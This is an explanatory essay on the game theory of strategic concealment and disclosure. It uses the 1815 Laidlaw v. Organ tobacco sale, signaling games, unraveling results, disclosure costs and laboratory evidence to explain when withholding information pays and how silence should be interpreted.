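# Strategic Concealment: How Withholding Information Gains Advantage, and When It Is a Plausible Explanation

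## What counts as strategic concealment

Strategic concealment is withholding information from others to influence what they do. Sellers conceal faults in their goods, and governments the size of their arsenals. The concealed information is private information, which one party knows and another would act on if they knew it. Economists study concealment with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose. Courts and moral philosophers have argued for much longer over when the person who knows more has a duty to speak.

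### A tobacco sale in New Orleans

In February 1815 New Orleans held a great deal of tobacco that nobody could ship because a British blockade had closed the port. Britain and the United States had been at war since 1812. On the night of Saturday 18 February, three men named Livingston, White and Shepherd came from the British fleet with news that negotiators at Ghent had signed a peace treaty. White published the news in a handbill by eight o'clock on Sunday morning. Shepherd's brother had already told a merchant named Hector Organ, and stood to receive a third of any profit Organ made from the news.

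Organ had spent the previous evening bargaining with Francis Girault, a partner in the trading house of Peter Laidlaw & Co., over 111 hogsheads (large casks) of tobacco. Soon after sunrise he called on Girault again. Girault, who had not heard about the peace, asked whether there was any news that would raise the price. The record in the Supreme Court case *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817) contains no answer from Organ. They closed the sale at $7,544.69, and Organ received the bill between eight and nine. The peace raised the price of tobacco by 30 to 50 per cent, or about $2,260 to $3,770 on that bill.

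The firm delivered the tobacco and then, by Organ's account, took it back by force, so Organ sued. The trial judge refused to let Girault testify because his firm was a party to the suit, so Girault never told the jury what reply he got to his question. The judge instructed the jury to find for Organ, and the firm took the case to the Supreme Court.

Chief Justice John Marshall held that Organ had no duty to share what he knew, because the opposite rule would be hard to limit when both sides had equal access to the news. But he added that neither party may "say or do anything tending to impose upon the other", and that the trial judge should have let the jury decide whether Organ had done so. The Court therefore reversed the judgment Organ had won and ordered a new trial.

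### Sender, receiver and the meaning of a silence

Later models of concealment have the same roles as that Sunday morning. Sobel's *Signaling Games* (2007) gives the standard form. A sender learns some fact, which economists call the sender's type, and chooses a signal. A receiver sees the signal but not the type, and takes an action. Before the signal arrives, the receiver has a prior belief, which is a probability for each possible type. Each player's payoff may depend on the type, the signal and the action.

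Organ is the sender, because keeping quiet is one of the signals open to him. His type is whether he has heard of the peace. Girault is the receiver, and he must either sell at the price under discussion or wait. Girault's prior belief in good news was probably low. Charles Ingersoll, the lawyer for Laidlaw's side, told the Court that the peace had surprised even Washington, and New Orleans had lately seen some of the worst fighting of the war. But Girault presumably thought good news was possible, since he asked Organ whether there was any.

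Some invented numbers show how much Girault should have inferred from Organ's silence. Suppose that on 10 mornings in every 100 the buyer who calls has news that will raise the price. A buyer with news dodges the question 8 times in 10 and otherwise denies having any. A buyer without news dodges it once in 10, out of habit or bad manners, and otherwise truthfully says there is none. Over 100 mornings, Girault can expect 8 dodges from buyers with news and 9 from buyers without, so the chance that a buyer who dodges has news is 8 in 17, or about 47 per cent.

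That calculation is Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(news | silence) = P(silence | news) × P(news) ÷ P(silence) = 0.8 × 0.1 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 0.47

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) uses the same rule in the form of odds, which is often easier to use. The odds after the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another. Girault starts at odds of 1 to 9 that the buyer has news. A buyer with news is eight times as likely to dodge the question as a buyer without, so the odds rise to 8 to 9.

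The two lawyers in the case were in effect arguing about this ratio. Ingersoll said that silence after such a question was equivalent to a false answer. That is right only if Girault was entitled to take the silence as a "no", which requires that buyers with news be less likely to keep quiet than buyers without it, perhaps because a decent merchant who has news shares it when asked. Francis Scott Key, representing Organ, replied that Girault might as well have taken the silence as a "yes". If both readings were equally justified, the ratio is 1, and the silence should not have changed what Girault believed.

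### When the beliefs and the behaviour fit

Girault's belief matters because it affects whether he sells or waits. Suppose waiting a day earns him $3,000 if there is news and loses him a sale worth $500 if there is none. Waiting is then the better choice whenever the chance of news is above one in seven, or about 14 per cent. He therefore sells at his prior of 10 per cent but waits at 47 per cent.

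But if Girault turns away every buyer who dodges, a buyer with news has no reason to dodge. He does better to say that there is no news, as most buyers without news do, and Girault will sell to him. The pattern that produced the 47 per cent cannot last once people notice how Girault responds to it. What game theorists look for instead is an equilibrium, a set of strategies and beliefs in which nobody gains by changing their own strategy and the beliefs fit what people do. Sobel writes this as three conditions: the sender uses only signals that serve him best given how the receiver responds, the receiver takes only actions that serve him best given his beliefs, and those beliefs follow from the sender's strategy by Bayes' rule,

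β(t, s) = μ(t, s) π(t) ÷ Σ μ(t′, s) π(t′)

where π(t) is the prior probability of type t, μ(t, s) is the probability that a sender of type t sends signal s, β(t, s) is the receiver's belief in type t after seeing s, and the sum runs over every type t′.

In the tobacco game there is an equilibrium in which every buyer dodges the question, whether or not he has news. The dodge then carries no information, so Girault's estimate stays at 10 per cent and he sells. A buyer with news would lose his bargain by speaking, and a buyer without news already has his sale. Economists call this a pooling equilibrium because all types send the same signal. In a separating equilibrium, each type sends a different signal and the receiver learns the sender's type. The tobacco game has no separating equilibrium if buyers can lie without penalty. If only buyers without news said "none", Girault would sell to anyone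 who said it, so buyers with news would say it too.

Bayes' rule does not determine what to believe after an event that has probability zero, which matters for interpreting silence. Suppose that in equilibrium every buyer dodges the question. If one buyer instead answers "none", the rule gives Girault no belief about that buyer, because the formula divides zero by zero. The theorist has to supply the belief with a further assumption, and Sobel notes that without such assumptions a signaling game typically has a great many equilibria. The same problem arises in a model where everyone is expected to speak, because silence then has probability zero.

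### Proof and talk

The discussion so far assumed that the buyer's statements were free to make and that the receiver could not check them. Economists call such statements cheap talk. Sobel's example is a telephone message from an old friend, which takes almost no effort to leave and can say anything, regardless of what the friend knows. A doctor's framed diploma is different. Forging one carries heavy penalties, so a patient can reasonably take it as genuine, but the doctor doesn't have to hang every diploma she has. Her degrees are verifiable information, meaning that she can prove them by disclosing them, so she can withhold them but not fake them.

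In Milgrom's game, a salesman has several pieces of data about his product and may report or conceal any of them. He cannot misreport them, either because a demonstration would expose him or because truth-in-advertising laws would punish him. His report may be exact, or so vague that it rules nothing out. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) uses the same rule, letting a sender name any set of possibilities that contains the truth. The maker of a lamp that burns for six hours can say "six hours", "at least four", or nothing, but he cannot say "at least eight".

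The restriction changes what the receiver may believe. Ali and colleagues add to the usual equilibrium conditions a requirement that beliefs respect the evidence, so a customer who hears "at least four" must assign zero probability to a quality of three. Cheap talk has no such condition, because a seller can make any claim about a lamp of any quality.

Organ's news falls between the two. A buyer who had heard of the peace might have been able to prove it, since British newspapers had printed Lord Bathurst's letter to the Lord Mayor of London announcing the treaty, but a buyer who had heard nothing could not have proved his ignorance. Marshall's warning about imposing on the other party changes this a little. If a merchant with news may lose his bargain in court for falsely answering "none" but not for staying silent, he can withhold the news but cannot safely deny having it, which puts him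 close to the position of Milgrom's salesman.

### Ways of keeping someone from knowing

The simplest way to conceal information is to withhold it, which is all the record shows Organ doing. Withholding is strategic when someone does it to influence what another person does. A rough test is whether they would still keep quiet if the information would not change the other person's behavior. Organ would have had no reason to. A man who doesn't mention his illness to a shopkeeper is merely being private, since he would keep it to himself anyway, but he is concealing it strategically if he hides it from a life insurer to influence its decision about covering him.

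Strategic concealment is not wrong by definition. Cicero asked whether a corn merchant who reaches Rhodes during a famine, knowing that other grain ships are close behind him, may sell at the famine price without mentioning them. The Stoic Diogenes thought he could, but his pupil Antipater disagreed. The notes printed with the Supreme Court decision reproduce a long discussion of the case by the French jurist Robert Pothier. He reports that most writers on natural law sided with the merchant, whose profit they saw as a reward for his speed and the risk of his voyage. Pothier himself had trouble excusing a man who sells a cask for a hundred livres when he knows it will fetch only twenty in two days. None of them doubted that the merchant was withholding the news to get a higher price, which makes him a strategic concealer whether or not he was wrong to do it.

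A lie also counts when its purpose is to hide a truth. If Organ had answered "none", he would have concealed the peace more thoroughly than he did by saying nothing. But a buyer who spreads an invented rumour of a longer blockade to push the price down is deceiving people rather than concealing what he knows about the market. He hides only that he made the rumour up, and he needs no private information about the market to do it.

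Someone can also conceal a fact without saying anything false, by wording it too vaguely for the receiver to use or by burying it among a thousand others. In Milgrom's game, the vaguest permitted report rules nothing out, so it gives the buyer no more information than silence would. The Roman jurist Florentinus, whom Pothier quotes, grouped the seller who speaks obscurely in order to deceive with the seller who slyly hides a thing. Such obscurity hides particular information, whereas strategic opacity keeps others unsure whether there is anything to know, or what it amounts to, because the doubt itself is useful.

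When other people have the information, the concealer has to suppress it by stopping them from passing it on. If Organ had paid White to hold the handbill until Monday, he would have suppressed the news as well as withheld it. Suppression counts as strategic concealment if it meets the same condition about the concealer's reason.

Deliberate ignorance, choosing not to learn something because knowing it would be a disadvantage, is hard to classify because a person who never finds out has nothing to withhold. It seems best to go by the reason again. A firm that leaves a product untested because it would have to publish a bad result is keeping information from its customers by making sure that nobody has it. Someone who refuses a genetic test out of dread is concealing nothing, but someone who refuses it so that no insurer can ask for the result is concealing something, as the firm is. Ali and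 colleagues point out, though, that since 2008 American law has barred health insurers from basing their contracts on such results.

### Three explanations of a silence

So far we have known the reason for the silence, but an outsider usually has to infer it. Suppose White's handbill had not come out until Tuesday, and a planter who had sold his crop on Monday wanted to know why it was late. The news might not have reached the city, in which case no one was to blame. If it had, three kinds of explanation are possible.

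Silence is by design when someone keeps or arranges it because of what outsiders will do without the information. White and his friends kept the news to themselves while they bought tobacco, which is strategic concealment as defined above.

Incentive drift is silence that builds up because people are rewarded for it, though nobody chose it for its effect on outsiders. Perhaps every printer in town had learned that a false report of peace loses customers and that a true one, a day early, brings no reward. Each of them then waited for another to print the news first. They were acting in their own interest, but they weren't trying to keep the planter ignorant.

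Silence is due to incompetence when someone lost, missed, misunderstood or forgot to pass on the information, and nobody intended the silence or was rewarded for it. For example, a letter might lie unopened at the bottom of a mailbag.

A silence can become strategic after it has begun. Suppose one printer noticed on Sunday that all the others were holding back the news, and then held it back himself so that a cousin could go on buying tobacco. His silence was strategic from that moment, whatever it had been before. The planter could not have seen the change on Monday, because there was still no handbill, just as there would have been none if the letter had still been in the mailbag. Two explanations that predict exactly the same visible facts are observationally equivalent, so examining those facts more closely would not help him choose between them.

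## Why silence should give the secret away

In the tobacco game every buyer could dodge Girault's question, because a buyer without news had no way to prove it. When senders can prove what they know, it is much harder to benefit from silence, and around 1980 several economists worked out conditions under which silence never helps. Viscusi (1978), in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, took examples from the labor market, where people of above-average quality do badly if employers pay everyone for the average. They can leave the market or get a certificate. Viscusi wrote that certification "unravels from the top down". According to the survey *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), this was the first use of the word for what economists now call unraveling, the chain of inferences by which silence comes to mean the worst news, so that everyone with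 better news discloses it.

Grossman and Hart's *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids* (1980) applied the idea to bidders who must state why they want a company's shares. Grossman generalized their result in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Milgrom proved a version for his salesman example the same year.

### Five lamps

Suppose a lamp is worth $1, $2, $3, $4 or $5 to any buyer, and each value is equally likely. The seller knows the value and can either prove it with a free demonstration or say nothing. The buyer pays whatever she expects the lamp to be worth.

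If all five kinds of seller kept quiet, buyers would pay the average value, $3. Sellers of $4 and $5 lamps would do better to prove what they have. A silent seller must then have a lamp worth $1, $2 or $3, so buyers would pay him only $2, and the seller of a $3 lamp should prove its value too. That leaves the $1 and $2 lamps, for which a buyer would pay $1.50, so the seller of the $2 lamp also proves its value. Only the $1 lamp remains, and its seller gets $1 whether he speaks or not.

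A buyer can work through this whole chain of reasoning the first time she meets a silent seller. Grossman stresses that she needs no past experience of how sellers behave.

If the seller of the $1 lamp also demonstrates it, no seller is silent in equilibrium, so Bayes' rule no longer determines what the buyer should infer from silence. The sellers' incentives still do. If the buyer would pay even slightly more than $1 for an undemonstrated lamp, the seller of the $1 lamp would stop demonstrating it. For every seller to keep demonstrating, the buyer must therefore treat silence as a sign of the worst lamp.

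Vague statements work no better than silence. Grossman's example is a box that can hold 100 apples. If the seller says it contains at least six, the buyer should conclude that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. Milgrom calls this attitude "extreme skepticism".

For the general proof, let *q* be the quality of the seller's product and *p(q)* the price he gets for it in some equilibrium.

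1. He can always prove *q* and receive *q*, so *p(q)* ≥ *q* for every quality.
2. The buyer pays the average quality of the sellers who would have sent the message she received. Over all sellers, then, the average price equals the average quality.
3. If the price is never below the quality and the two have the same average, the price cannot be above the quality anywhere. So *p(q)* = *q* for every quality, and nobody gains by concealing anything.

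Neither the example nor the proof includes a competing seller. Grossman deliberately chose a monopolist who will never see his customers again, because such a seller has the most to gain by misleading them. Even he ends up telling the whole truth, because the buyer's suspicion forces him to. Grossman was interested in what this meant for regulation. His model assumes a law against lying, and with that law in place, also requiring sellers to disclose would change nothing.

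### What the argument needs

Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the result. Several apply only to markets, such as the assumption that all buyers have the same tastes, but four matter wherever someone might want to conceal something.

Silence gives the secret away only if the receiver knows that the sender is informed. In Milgrom's game the buyer can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know". If the buyer couldn't, a seller who knew his lamp was worth $1 could stay silent and pass for one who had never tested his stock.

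For silence to give the secret away, disclosure must be free and verifiable. The seller of the $2 lamp gains only 50 cents by proving its value, so he would keep quiet if the demonstration cost him 60 cents. Grossman's diamond seller can guarantee a weight in writing and take the stone back if an independent party finds it lighter. A doctor who calls himself the best ulcer doctor in the world can't offer such a guarantee, because nobody could settle what "best" means. Disclosure in the tobacco game wasn't verifiable, because a buyer without news couldn't prove that he had none.

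A seller who cannot prove quality can sometimes offer a warranty instead. Grossman considers a car whose quality nobody can verify, although anyone can see when it breaks down. A cautious buyer would accept full cover at the right price whatever the car's quality, so she can infer that a seller who offers less must expect to gain at her expense, and she refuses. Every seller therefore offers full cover. The buyer never learns how good the car is, but with full cover its quality no longer matters to her.

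The sender must also gain from every improvement in the receiver's opinion. The $5 seller starts the unraveling because $5 is more than $3. If he would get the same price either way, he might as well stay silent, and buyers couldn't tell his silence from that of sellers with worse lamps.

Finally, the receiver must follow the reasoning through every step. A buyer who works out that the $4 and $5 sellers would speak, but stops there, pays $2 when a seller is silent and so overpays for the worst lamp. She also has to know that proof was available. Dranove and Jin note that most patients are unaware of hospital report cards, so they presumably see nothing odd in a hospital that doesn't mention its score.

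Nobody can profit from concealment in equilibrium unless at least one of the four assumptions fails, so anyone who suspects a profitable secret should be able to say which one has failed. Even when an assumption fails, the secret may still come out. If a demonstration costs 60 cents, for example, the sellers of the $3, $4 and $5 lamps still demonstrate them, and the seller of the worst lamp gains only 50 cents, because buyers can't tell it from the $2 lamp.

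### Several senders and one receiver

If one sender already discloses everything, a second sender who knows the same facts adds nothing. A second sender can matter when one of the assumptions fails, for example when the receiver reasons badly. Suppose a rival shopkeeper also knows what the lamp is worth, can prove it, and wants the price to be low. The buyer is naive and takes silence to mean the lamp is worth the average, $3. The seller will prove the lamp's value if it is $4 or $5, and the rival will prove it if it is $1 or $2. If neither speaks, the lamp is worth $3, so the naive buyer always pays the right price.

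That works because the two shopkeepers have the same evidence and opposite interests. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, studied senders who hold different evidence. In their model, the receiver wants to know whether a claim is true. Each sender may or may not have a piece of evidence, and can either show it or pretend to have none. Given whether the claim is true, the senders' evidence is independent. Each sender wants to either raise or lower the receiver's belief in the claim as much as possible. Unraveling is incomplete even with one sender, because he may truly have no evidence. He shows any evidence he has only if it is favorable enough.

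Kartik and colleagues prove that if showing and hiding evidence are both free, each sender shows exactly what he would have shown alone. Whatever the others add, his best choice is the message that leaves the receiver with the belief most favorable to him.

The effect of a second sender depends on whether disclosure or concealment is more costly. Disclosure can require lawyers' fees or risk revealing a recipe to competitors, while concealment can lead to fines. In 2015 American regulators fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of claims of death and injury.

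In an invented example, a receiver starts out 50 per cent sure of a claim. The sender wants her to believe it, and half the time he has evidence, which is equally likely to justify any belief from 0 to 100 per cent. Showing it hurts him as much as a ten-point drop in her belief would. If he is the only sender, he shows evidence that justifies a belief above about 52 per cent, and if she sees nothing, she ends up about 42 per cent sure. At the 52 per cent threshold, showing the evidence would raise her belief by ten points, which just offsets the harm to him of showing it.

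The borderline sender shows less when there is a second sender than he would alone. He thinks the claim is 52 per cent likely, so he expects any further evidence to move the receiver's belief, on average, from 42 towards 52 per cent. In the extreme case where the other sender's evidence would settle the question, he expects her belief to average 52 per cent even if he says nothing, so he has no reason to pay to show his own.

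If the ten-point penalty is for hiding the evidence instead, the borderline sender's belief is about 32 per cent, while the receiver's belief after silence is again about 42 per cent. The sender now expects further evidence to hurt him, so he shows more.

Kartik and colleagues conclude that extra senders always help the receiver when concealing information is costly. When disclosing it is costly instead, a second sender can leave her worse off than one would, even if the two senders have opposing interests. Lowering the cost of disclosure can also hurt her. This usefully corrects the idea that an adversarial process must bring out the truth, but it shows only that such harm is possible, and the proof assumes independent evidence and senders who value each point of change in the receiver's belief equally. They note that a general treatment of correlated evidence looks intractable.

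### Partial truths

Grossman's apple seller could tell partial truths, but he gained nothing by it. His buyers could pay a little more for each extra apple, so he lost money by understating the number. Many decisions don't allow such small adjustments. A judge convicts or acquits, and a shopper often buys at the marked price or not at all.

Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, study a receiver who chooses from a finite list of actions. As in Milgrom's game, the sender may be vague but not false, and he cares only about which action the receiver takes. Titova and Zhang prove that in every equilibrium, the sender does at least as well as he would by revealing everything, and each action is the receiver's best choice on average across the cases in which she takes it. Conversely, any outcome that meets both conditions can arise in equilibrium if the truth fully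 determines the action.

Suppose the five lamps have a fixed price of $3.40. If every seller told the whole truth, only the $4 and $5 lamps would sell. But there is also an equilibrium in which every seller except the one with the $1 lamp says "worth at least $2". Those four lamps are worth $3.50 on average, so the buyer buys. Half the time she gets a $2 or $3 lamp, which she would have refused had she known its value. The seller of the $5 lamp could prove its value, but he gains nothing by doing so because his lamp already sells at the fixed price. The sellers still cannot lie, and the buyer reasons correctly. The only assumption that fails is that a seller gains whenever the buyer's opinion of his lamp improves.

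Titova and Zhang compare this with what the sender could achieve by committing to a labeling rule before learning the quality. In the lamp example, if the law allowed it, a seller who could commit would also put the "at least $2" label on one in six of the $1 lamps, and the buyer would still be just willing to buy. Without commitment this doesn't work, because a seller with a $1 lamp would always use the label. When the receiver has two actions, the advantage of commitment shrinks towards zero as the number of possible qualities grows and each becomes less likely, and it disappears when quality varies continuously.

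Ali and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in the opposite case, where the receiver can respond very flexibly. In their leading example, a shopper can prove to a monopolist how much she values a good before he sets the price. If she proves it exactly, he charges exactly that, so full disclosure never benefits her and no pool has to unravel. Under some further conditions, nearly every pair of payoffs that the two could reach through a rule fixed in advance can also be reached in an equilibrium where she chooses what to reveal.

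Once partial truths can succeed, a game may have many equilibria, and which one occurs may depend on how the receiver would interpret a message that nobody sends. Gieczewski and Titova (2026) illustrate this in *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* with a centrist incumbent seeking re-election, who knows whether conditions favor a left-wing or a right-wing challenger. The two cases are equally likely, and the incumbent can prove which one holds or stay silent. The voter gets 1 from the favored challenger, 0 from the other and 0.9 from the incumbent. If she learns nothing from silence, she expects only 0.5 from either challenger and re-elects the incumbent.

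In other equilibria, silence makes the voter at least 90 per cent sure that conditions favour one side, and she elects that side's challenger. The incumbent then always loses, and in some of these equilibria the voter learns the truth every time. Her suspicion resembles the lamp buyer's but is much less justified. Silence suggested a bad lamp because sellers of good lamps had a reason to speak up, whereas the incumbent has the same reason to keep quiet whichever side conditions favour.

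Gieczewski and Titova propose a test to exclude such readings. An equilibrium fails if some group of senders could announce a joint change of message that would benefit every member, provided the receiver correctly understands who would join. They prove that every equilibrium sorts senders into groups ranked by payoff. The equilibria that pass the test are, roughly, those built by repeatedly picking out the group that can get the highest payoff. Some games have no equilibrium that passes, and the paper gives conditions under which one exists. In the politician's case, only silence passes the test.

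In another of their examples, a seller has a product of high or low quality and a side issue, and revealing anything about the side issue lowers the seller's payoff. If all sellers kept quiet about everything, each would get about 0.71. But high-quality sellers can get 1 by proving their quality and revealing nothing else, so general silence fails the test. In the equilibrium that passes, they prove their quality and say nothing about the side issue, and a buyer should infer nothing about it from that silence.

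## When silence pays

The sellers of the five lamps could not profit from silence because buyers knew that every seller had tested his lamp. Suppose instead that a lamp can be worth any amount from nothing to $1, all equally likely, and that only half the sellers have tested theirs. A seller who has tested his lamp can still prove its value for free. A seller who hasn't must stay silent and cannot prove that he doesn't know the value.

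### Sellers who may not know

The unraveling starts as before. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would pay the average value, 50 cents, so anyone who knew that his lamp was worth more would prove it. Of every 100 sellers, 75 would still be silent. Fifty of them haven't tested their lamps, which are worth 50 cents on average, and the other 25 know that theirs are worth less than 50 cents. Buyers would then pay about 41.7 cents for a silent seller's lamp. Sellers who know that their lamps are worth between 41.7 and 50 cents would speak up, which would lower the price to about 41.4 cents, and the unraveling stops there. A seller who knows that his lamp is worth 30 cents can hide among the untested sellers and collect about 41 cents.

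In general, let *p* be the probability that a seller has tested his lamp, and *t* the cutoff below which tested sellers stay silent. A seller exactly at the cutoff does equally well either way, so *t* is also the price of an unproven lamp. That price is the average value of all the silent sellers' lamps:

t = [(1 − p) × ½ + pt × t/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + pt]

The untested sellers make up 1 − p of the market, and their lamps average ½. The tested sellers who stay silent make up pt, and their lamps average t/2. Multiplying out gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, which has one positive solution:

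t = [√(1 − p) − (1 − p)] ÷ p

With this cutoff, the silent share of the market, (1 − p) + pt, comes to √(1 − p).

| Probability that a seller has tested | Cutoff | Share of sellers who are silent | Share of silent sellers who are hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

As buyers become surer that sellers are informed, sellers can hide fewer bad lamps, but a silent seller is more likely to be hiding one. Even when 99 sellers in 100 have tested, the worst 9 per cent of tested lamps sell for more than they are worth. Buyers pay the right price on average, so the sellers who haven't tested bear the loss, because their lamps are worth 50 cents on average and sell for less.

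Dye made this argument in 1985, and Jung and Kwon (1988) developed it in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* for company managers who may or may not have news. Jiang's lecture slides, *Communication games between managers and market*, attribute the managers' advantage to the "benefit of doubt" that investors give them. This benefit shrinks as an earnings announcement approaches, because investors become surer that the managers know the result. Managers should therefore reveal more bad news near the announcement.

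Bad news from elsewhere can also end a silence. Suppose half the sellers have tested their lamps, and buyers learn that every lamp of a certain make is worth less than 50 cents. The price of an unproven lamp of that make falls from 41 to 21 cents, so the seller of the 30-cent lamp now proves its value. Jung and Kwon suggest that investors can recognize earlier withholding when managers respond to bad news by showing that things are less bad than investors feared. This inference depends on the assumption that the managers didn't learn the information in the meantime.

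In *How often do managers withhold information?*, Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic estimated a model of this kind from managers' annual earnings forecasts. They found that managers face some obstacle to disclosure 35 per cent of the time, that informed managers withhold their information 17 per cent of the time, and that silent managers have information 24 per cent of the time. These figures are consistent with each other if the obstacle is having nothing to disclose. Of 100 managers, 35 would then have no information and about 11 of the other 65 would withhold theirs, so about 11 of the 46 silent managers, or 24 per cent, would be concealing something.

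Bertomeu, Marinovic and colleagues (2022), in *The dynamics of concealment*, estimated much more concealment, using a model in which managers build up reputations. By their estimates, 80 per cent of firms manage information strategically, and firms conceal information about 40 per cent of the time. Both studies rely on managers' earnings forecasts, and nobody directly observes what a silent manager knew, so the gap between their estimates is presumably due largely to their models.

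Laboratory experiments avoid that difficulty because the experimenter decides who knows what. *Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) reviews two experiments in which the sender may be uninformed and reports that the results broadly match the theory.

### When proof is expensive

Now suppose that every seller has tested his lamp and buyers know it, but a demonstration costs *c*. Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) studied this case. Sellers stay silent if their lamps are worth less than some cutoff *t*. A seller at the cutoff gets *t* − *c* if he proves his lamp's value and *t*/2, the average value of the lamps below the cutoff, if he stays silent. These are equal when *t* = 2*c*. If a demonstration costs 10 cents, sellers of lamps worth less than 20 cents stay silent and get 10 cents. If it costs 50 cents or more, nobody pays for one.

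Only half of these silent sellers, those whose lamps are worth less than 10 cents, gain from the buyers' ignorance. The seller of a 15-cent lamp is selling it for 10 and would be glad if somebody else paid to prove its value. By contrast, when buyers were unsure which sellers had tested, every tested seller who stayed silent got more than his lamp was worth.

The share of sellers who stay silent can rise sharply with the cost of disclosure. Jiang derives the cutoff for values that follow a bell curve. With that cutoff, about 13 per cent of sellers stay silent if disclosure costs half a standard deviation of the value, and about 68 per cent do if it costs a full standard deviation.

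If a lamp maker can prove that his lamp is good only by showing how it works, his competitors can copy it, and the harm from copying may be greater than the cost of the demonstration. Accountants call this harm a proprietary cost. *Disclosure Policy and Competition* (Darrough, 1993) describes a firm that has to weigh the benefits of informing investors against what others can do with the same information.

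Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, combine these explanations in one model. Each sender has a cost of disclosure that only he knows. If the cost is the same for everyone, the model reduces to Verrecchia's. If it is zero for some senders and infinite for the rest, it reduces to Dye's, because a seller who hasn't tested his lamp could not prove its value at any price. In every case the price of silence *P* satisfies one equation:

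P = E[x | x < P + c]

Here x is the sender's value, and the right-hand side is the average value of senders who would rather accept P than pay c to prove x.

They then prove that, with the worst possible value set at zero, full disclosure can be an equilibrium despite such costs if and only if no sender's cost is greater than his value. A fixed cost of 10 cents fails this condition, because the seller of a 5-cent lamp would rather have it taken for a worthless one than pay 10 cents to prove its value. A cost that rises with the value can meet the condition.

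Suppose that proving a lamp's value lets competitors copy it, which costs the seller 60 per cent of that value. In one equilibrium, buyers assume that a lamp is worthless if its seller is silent, so every seller proves its value and keeps the other 40 per cent. In another, buyers infer nothing from silence and pay the average value, 50 cents. Even the seller of the best lamp, worth a dollar, then stays silent, because he would keep only 40 cents by proving its value.

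Bertomeu and colleagues consider the silent outcome more plausible. All the sellers would gain if buyers read silence as average, so they would all ask buyers to read it that way, and the buyers would be right to agree. Using a test similar to the one Gieczewski and Titova applied to the politician's silence, Bertomeu and colleagues prove that full disclosure never passes when there is also an equilibrium with some silence.

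They also found an odd way to restore full disclosure even when it costs too much. A seller with a 7-cent lamp who faces a 10-cent demonstration could publicly spend 7 cents on a demonstration that proves nothing, and buyers could take the amount he spent as the value of his lamp. He would end up with nothing, but he would do no better by staying silent if buyers assumed the worst. The three economists doubt that senders would settle on an arrangement that leaves so many of them with nothing.

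However, a positive cost of disclosure doesn't always keep senders silent. If very bad values are common enough, the average value of the silent senders may be so far below the cutoff that the sender at the cutoff always prefers to pay to disclose. In their example, the average of all values below any cutoff is at least one unit lower than the cutoff, so unraveling never stops if the fixed cost is less than one unit.

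The opposite happens when the worst types are nearly alike. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (Shrestha, Subedi and Shrestha, 2026) models people who can pay to prove how recent their information is. Information that is 40 days old is worth hardly more than information that is 41 days old, and the difference keeps shrinking with age, so any positive cost keeps the people with the stalest information silent.

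Both older models imply that a firm never reveals news below a certain cutoff, but real firms often announce bad news. Bertomeu and colleagues explain this by variation in costs, which they estimated from 19,060 yearly observations of firms that might have issued earnings forecasts. They estimate that firms had issued a forecast about 30 per cent of the time when earnings turned out one standard deviation below analysts' expectations, and about 38 per cent of the time when earnings turned out one standard deviation above them.

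That difference is small, so silence should lower an investor's estimate of earnings by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. The estimated cost of disclosure averages 1.8 standard deviations but varies widely. For about a third of firms it is negative, meaning that silence would hurt them, perhaps by exposing them to lawsuits. These results assume that a firm's cost is unrelated to its news. When the three economists drop that assumption, the data no longer determine a single answer.

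### Receivers who trust too much

Silence can also benefit senders when all of them are informed and disclosure is free, if receivers don't draw the right conclusion from it. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015, published in a journal in 2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* with 324 people in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. The participants played 45 rounds of a game much like the five lamps. In each round, the computer paired people at random and showed the sender a secret number from 1 to 5, all equally likely. The sender could report the number or say nothing, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number, in steps of a half. Receivers earned more the closer they came, and senders earned more the higher the receiver guessed. In equilibrium, senders report every number except perhaps 1, and receivers guess 1 when they hear nothing.

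The experimenters divided the players into three groups. In the first, players stayed senders or receivers throughout and got no feedback after each round. The second group got no feedback either, but the computer reassigned their roles every round. The third group also changed roles, and after each round the players saw the secret number, whether the sender had reported it, the receiver's guess and their own earnings.

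| | Fixed roles, no feedback | Changing roles, no feedback | Changing roles, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 1 | 11.0% | 10.7% | 11.2% |
| Senders who reported a 2 | 42.0% | 42.6% | 50.2% |
| Senders who reported a 3 | 81.8% | 77.9% | 84.8% |
| Senders who reported a 4 | 94.5% | 92.6% | 95.6% |
| Senders who reported a 5 | 96.8% | 92.9% | 94.9% |
| Average number when the sender was silent | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
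| Average guess when the sender was silent | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

Nearly all senders with a 4 or 5 reported their number, but the unraveling stopped around 2. Receivers guessed too high when senders stayed silent, and senders took advantage. Most of the gain went to senders with a 1. In the group with fixed roles, receivers guessed 2.24 on average when these senders stayed silent, compared with 1.25 when they reported. Senders with a 2 gained little, because receivers guessed slightly above 2 even when a sender reported a 2.

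After the 45 rounds, the experimenters asked everyone what they thought the other side had been doing. Senders were about right. Those with fixed roles thought receivers guessed 2.27 on average after a silence, and the true average was 2.24. Receivers with fixed roles thought senders had reported a 2 about 27 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 42 per cent, and they also underestimated how often senders reported a 3. These receivers had noticed that senders hide bad numbers, but they overestimated how often senders hid middling ones, which would make a silence seem more likely to mean a 2.

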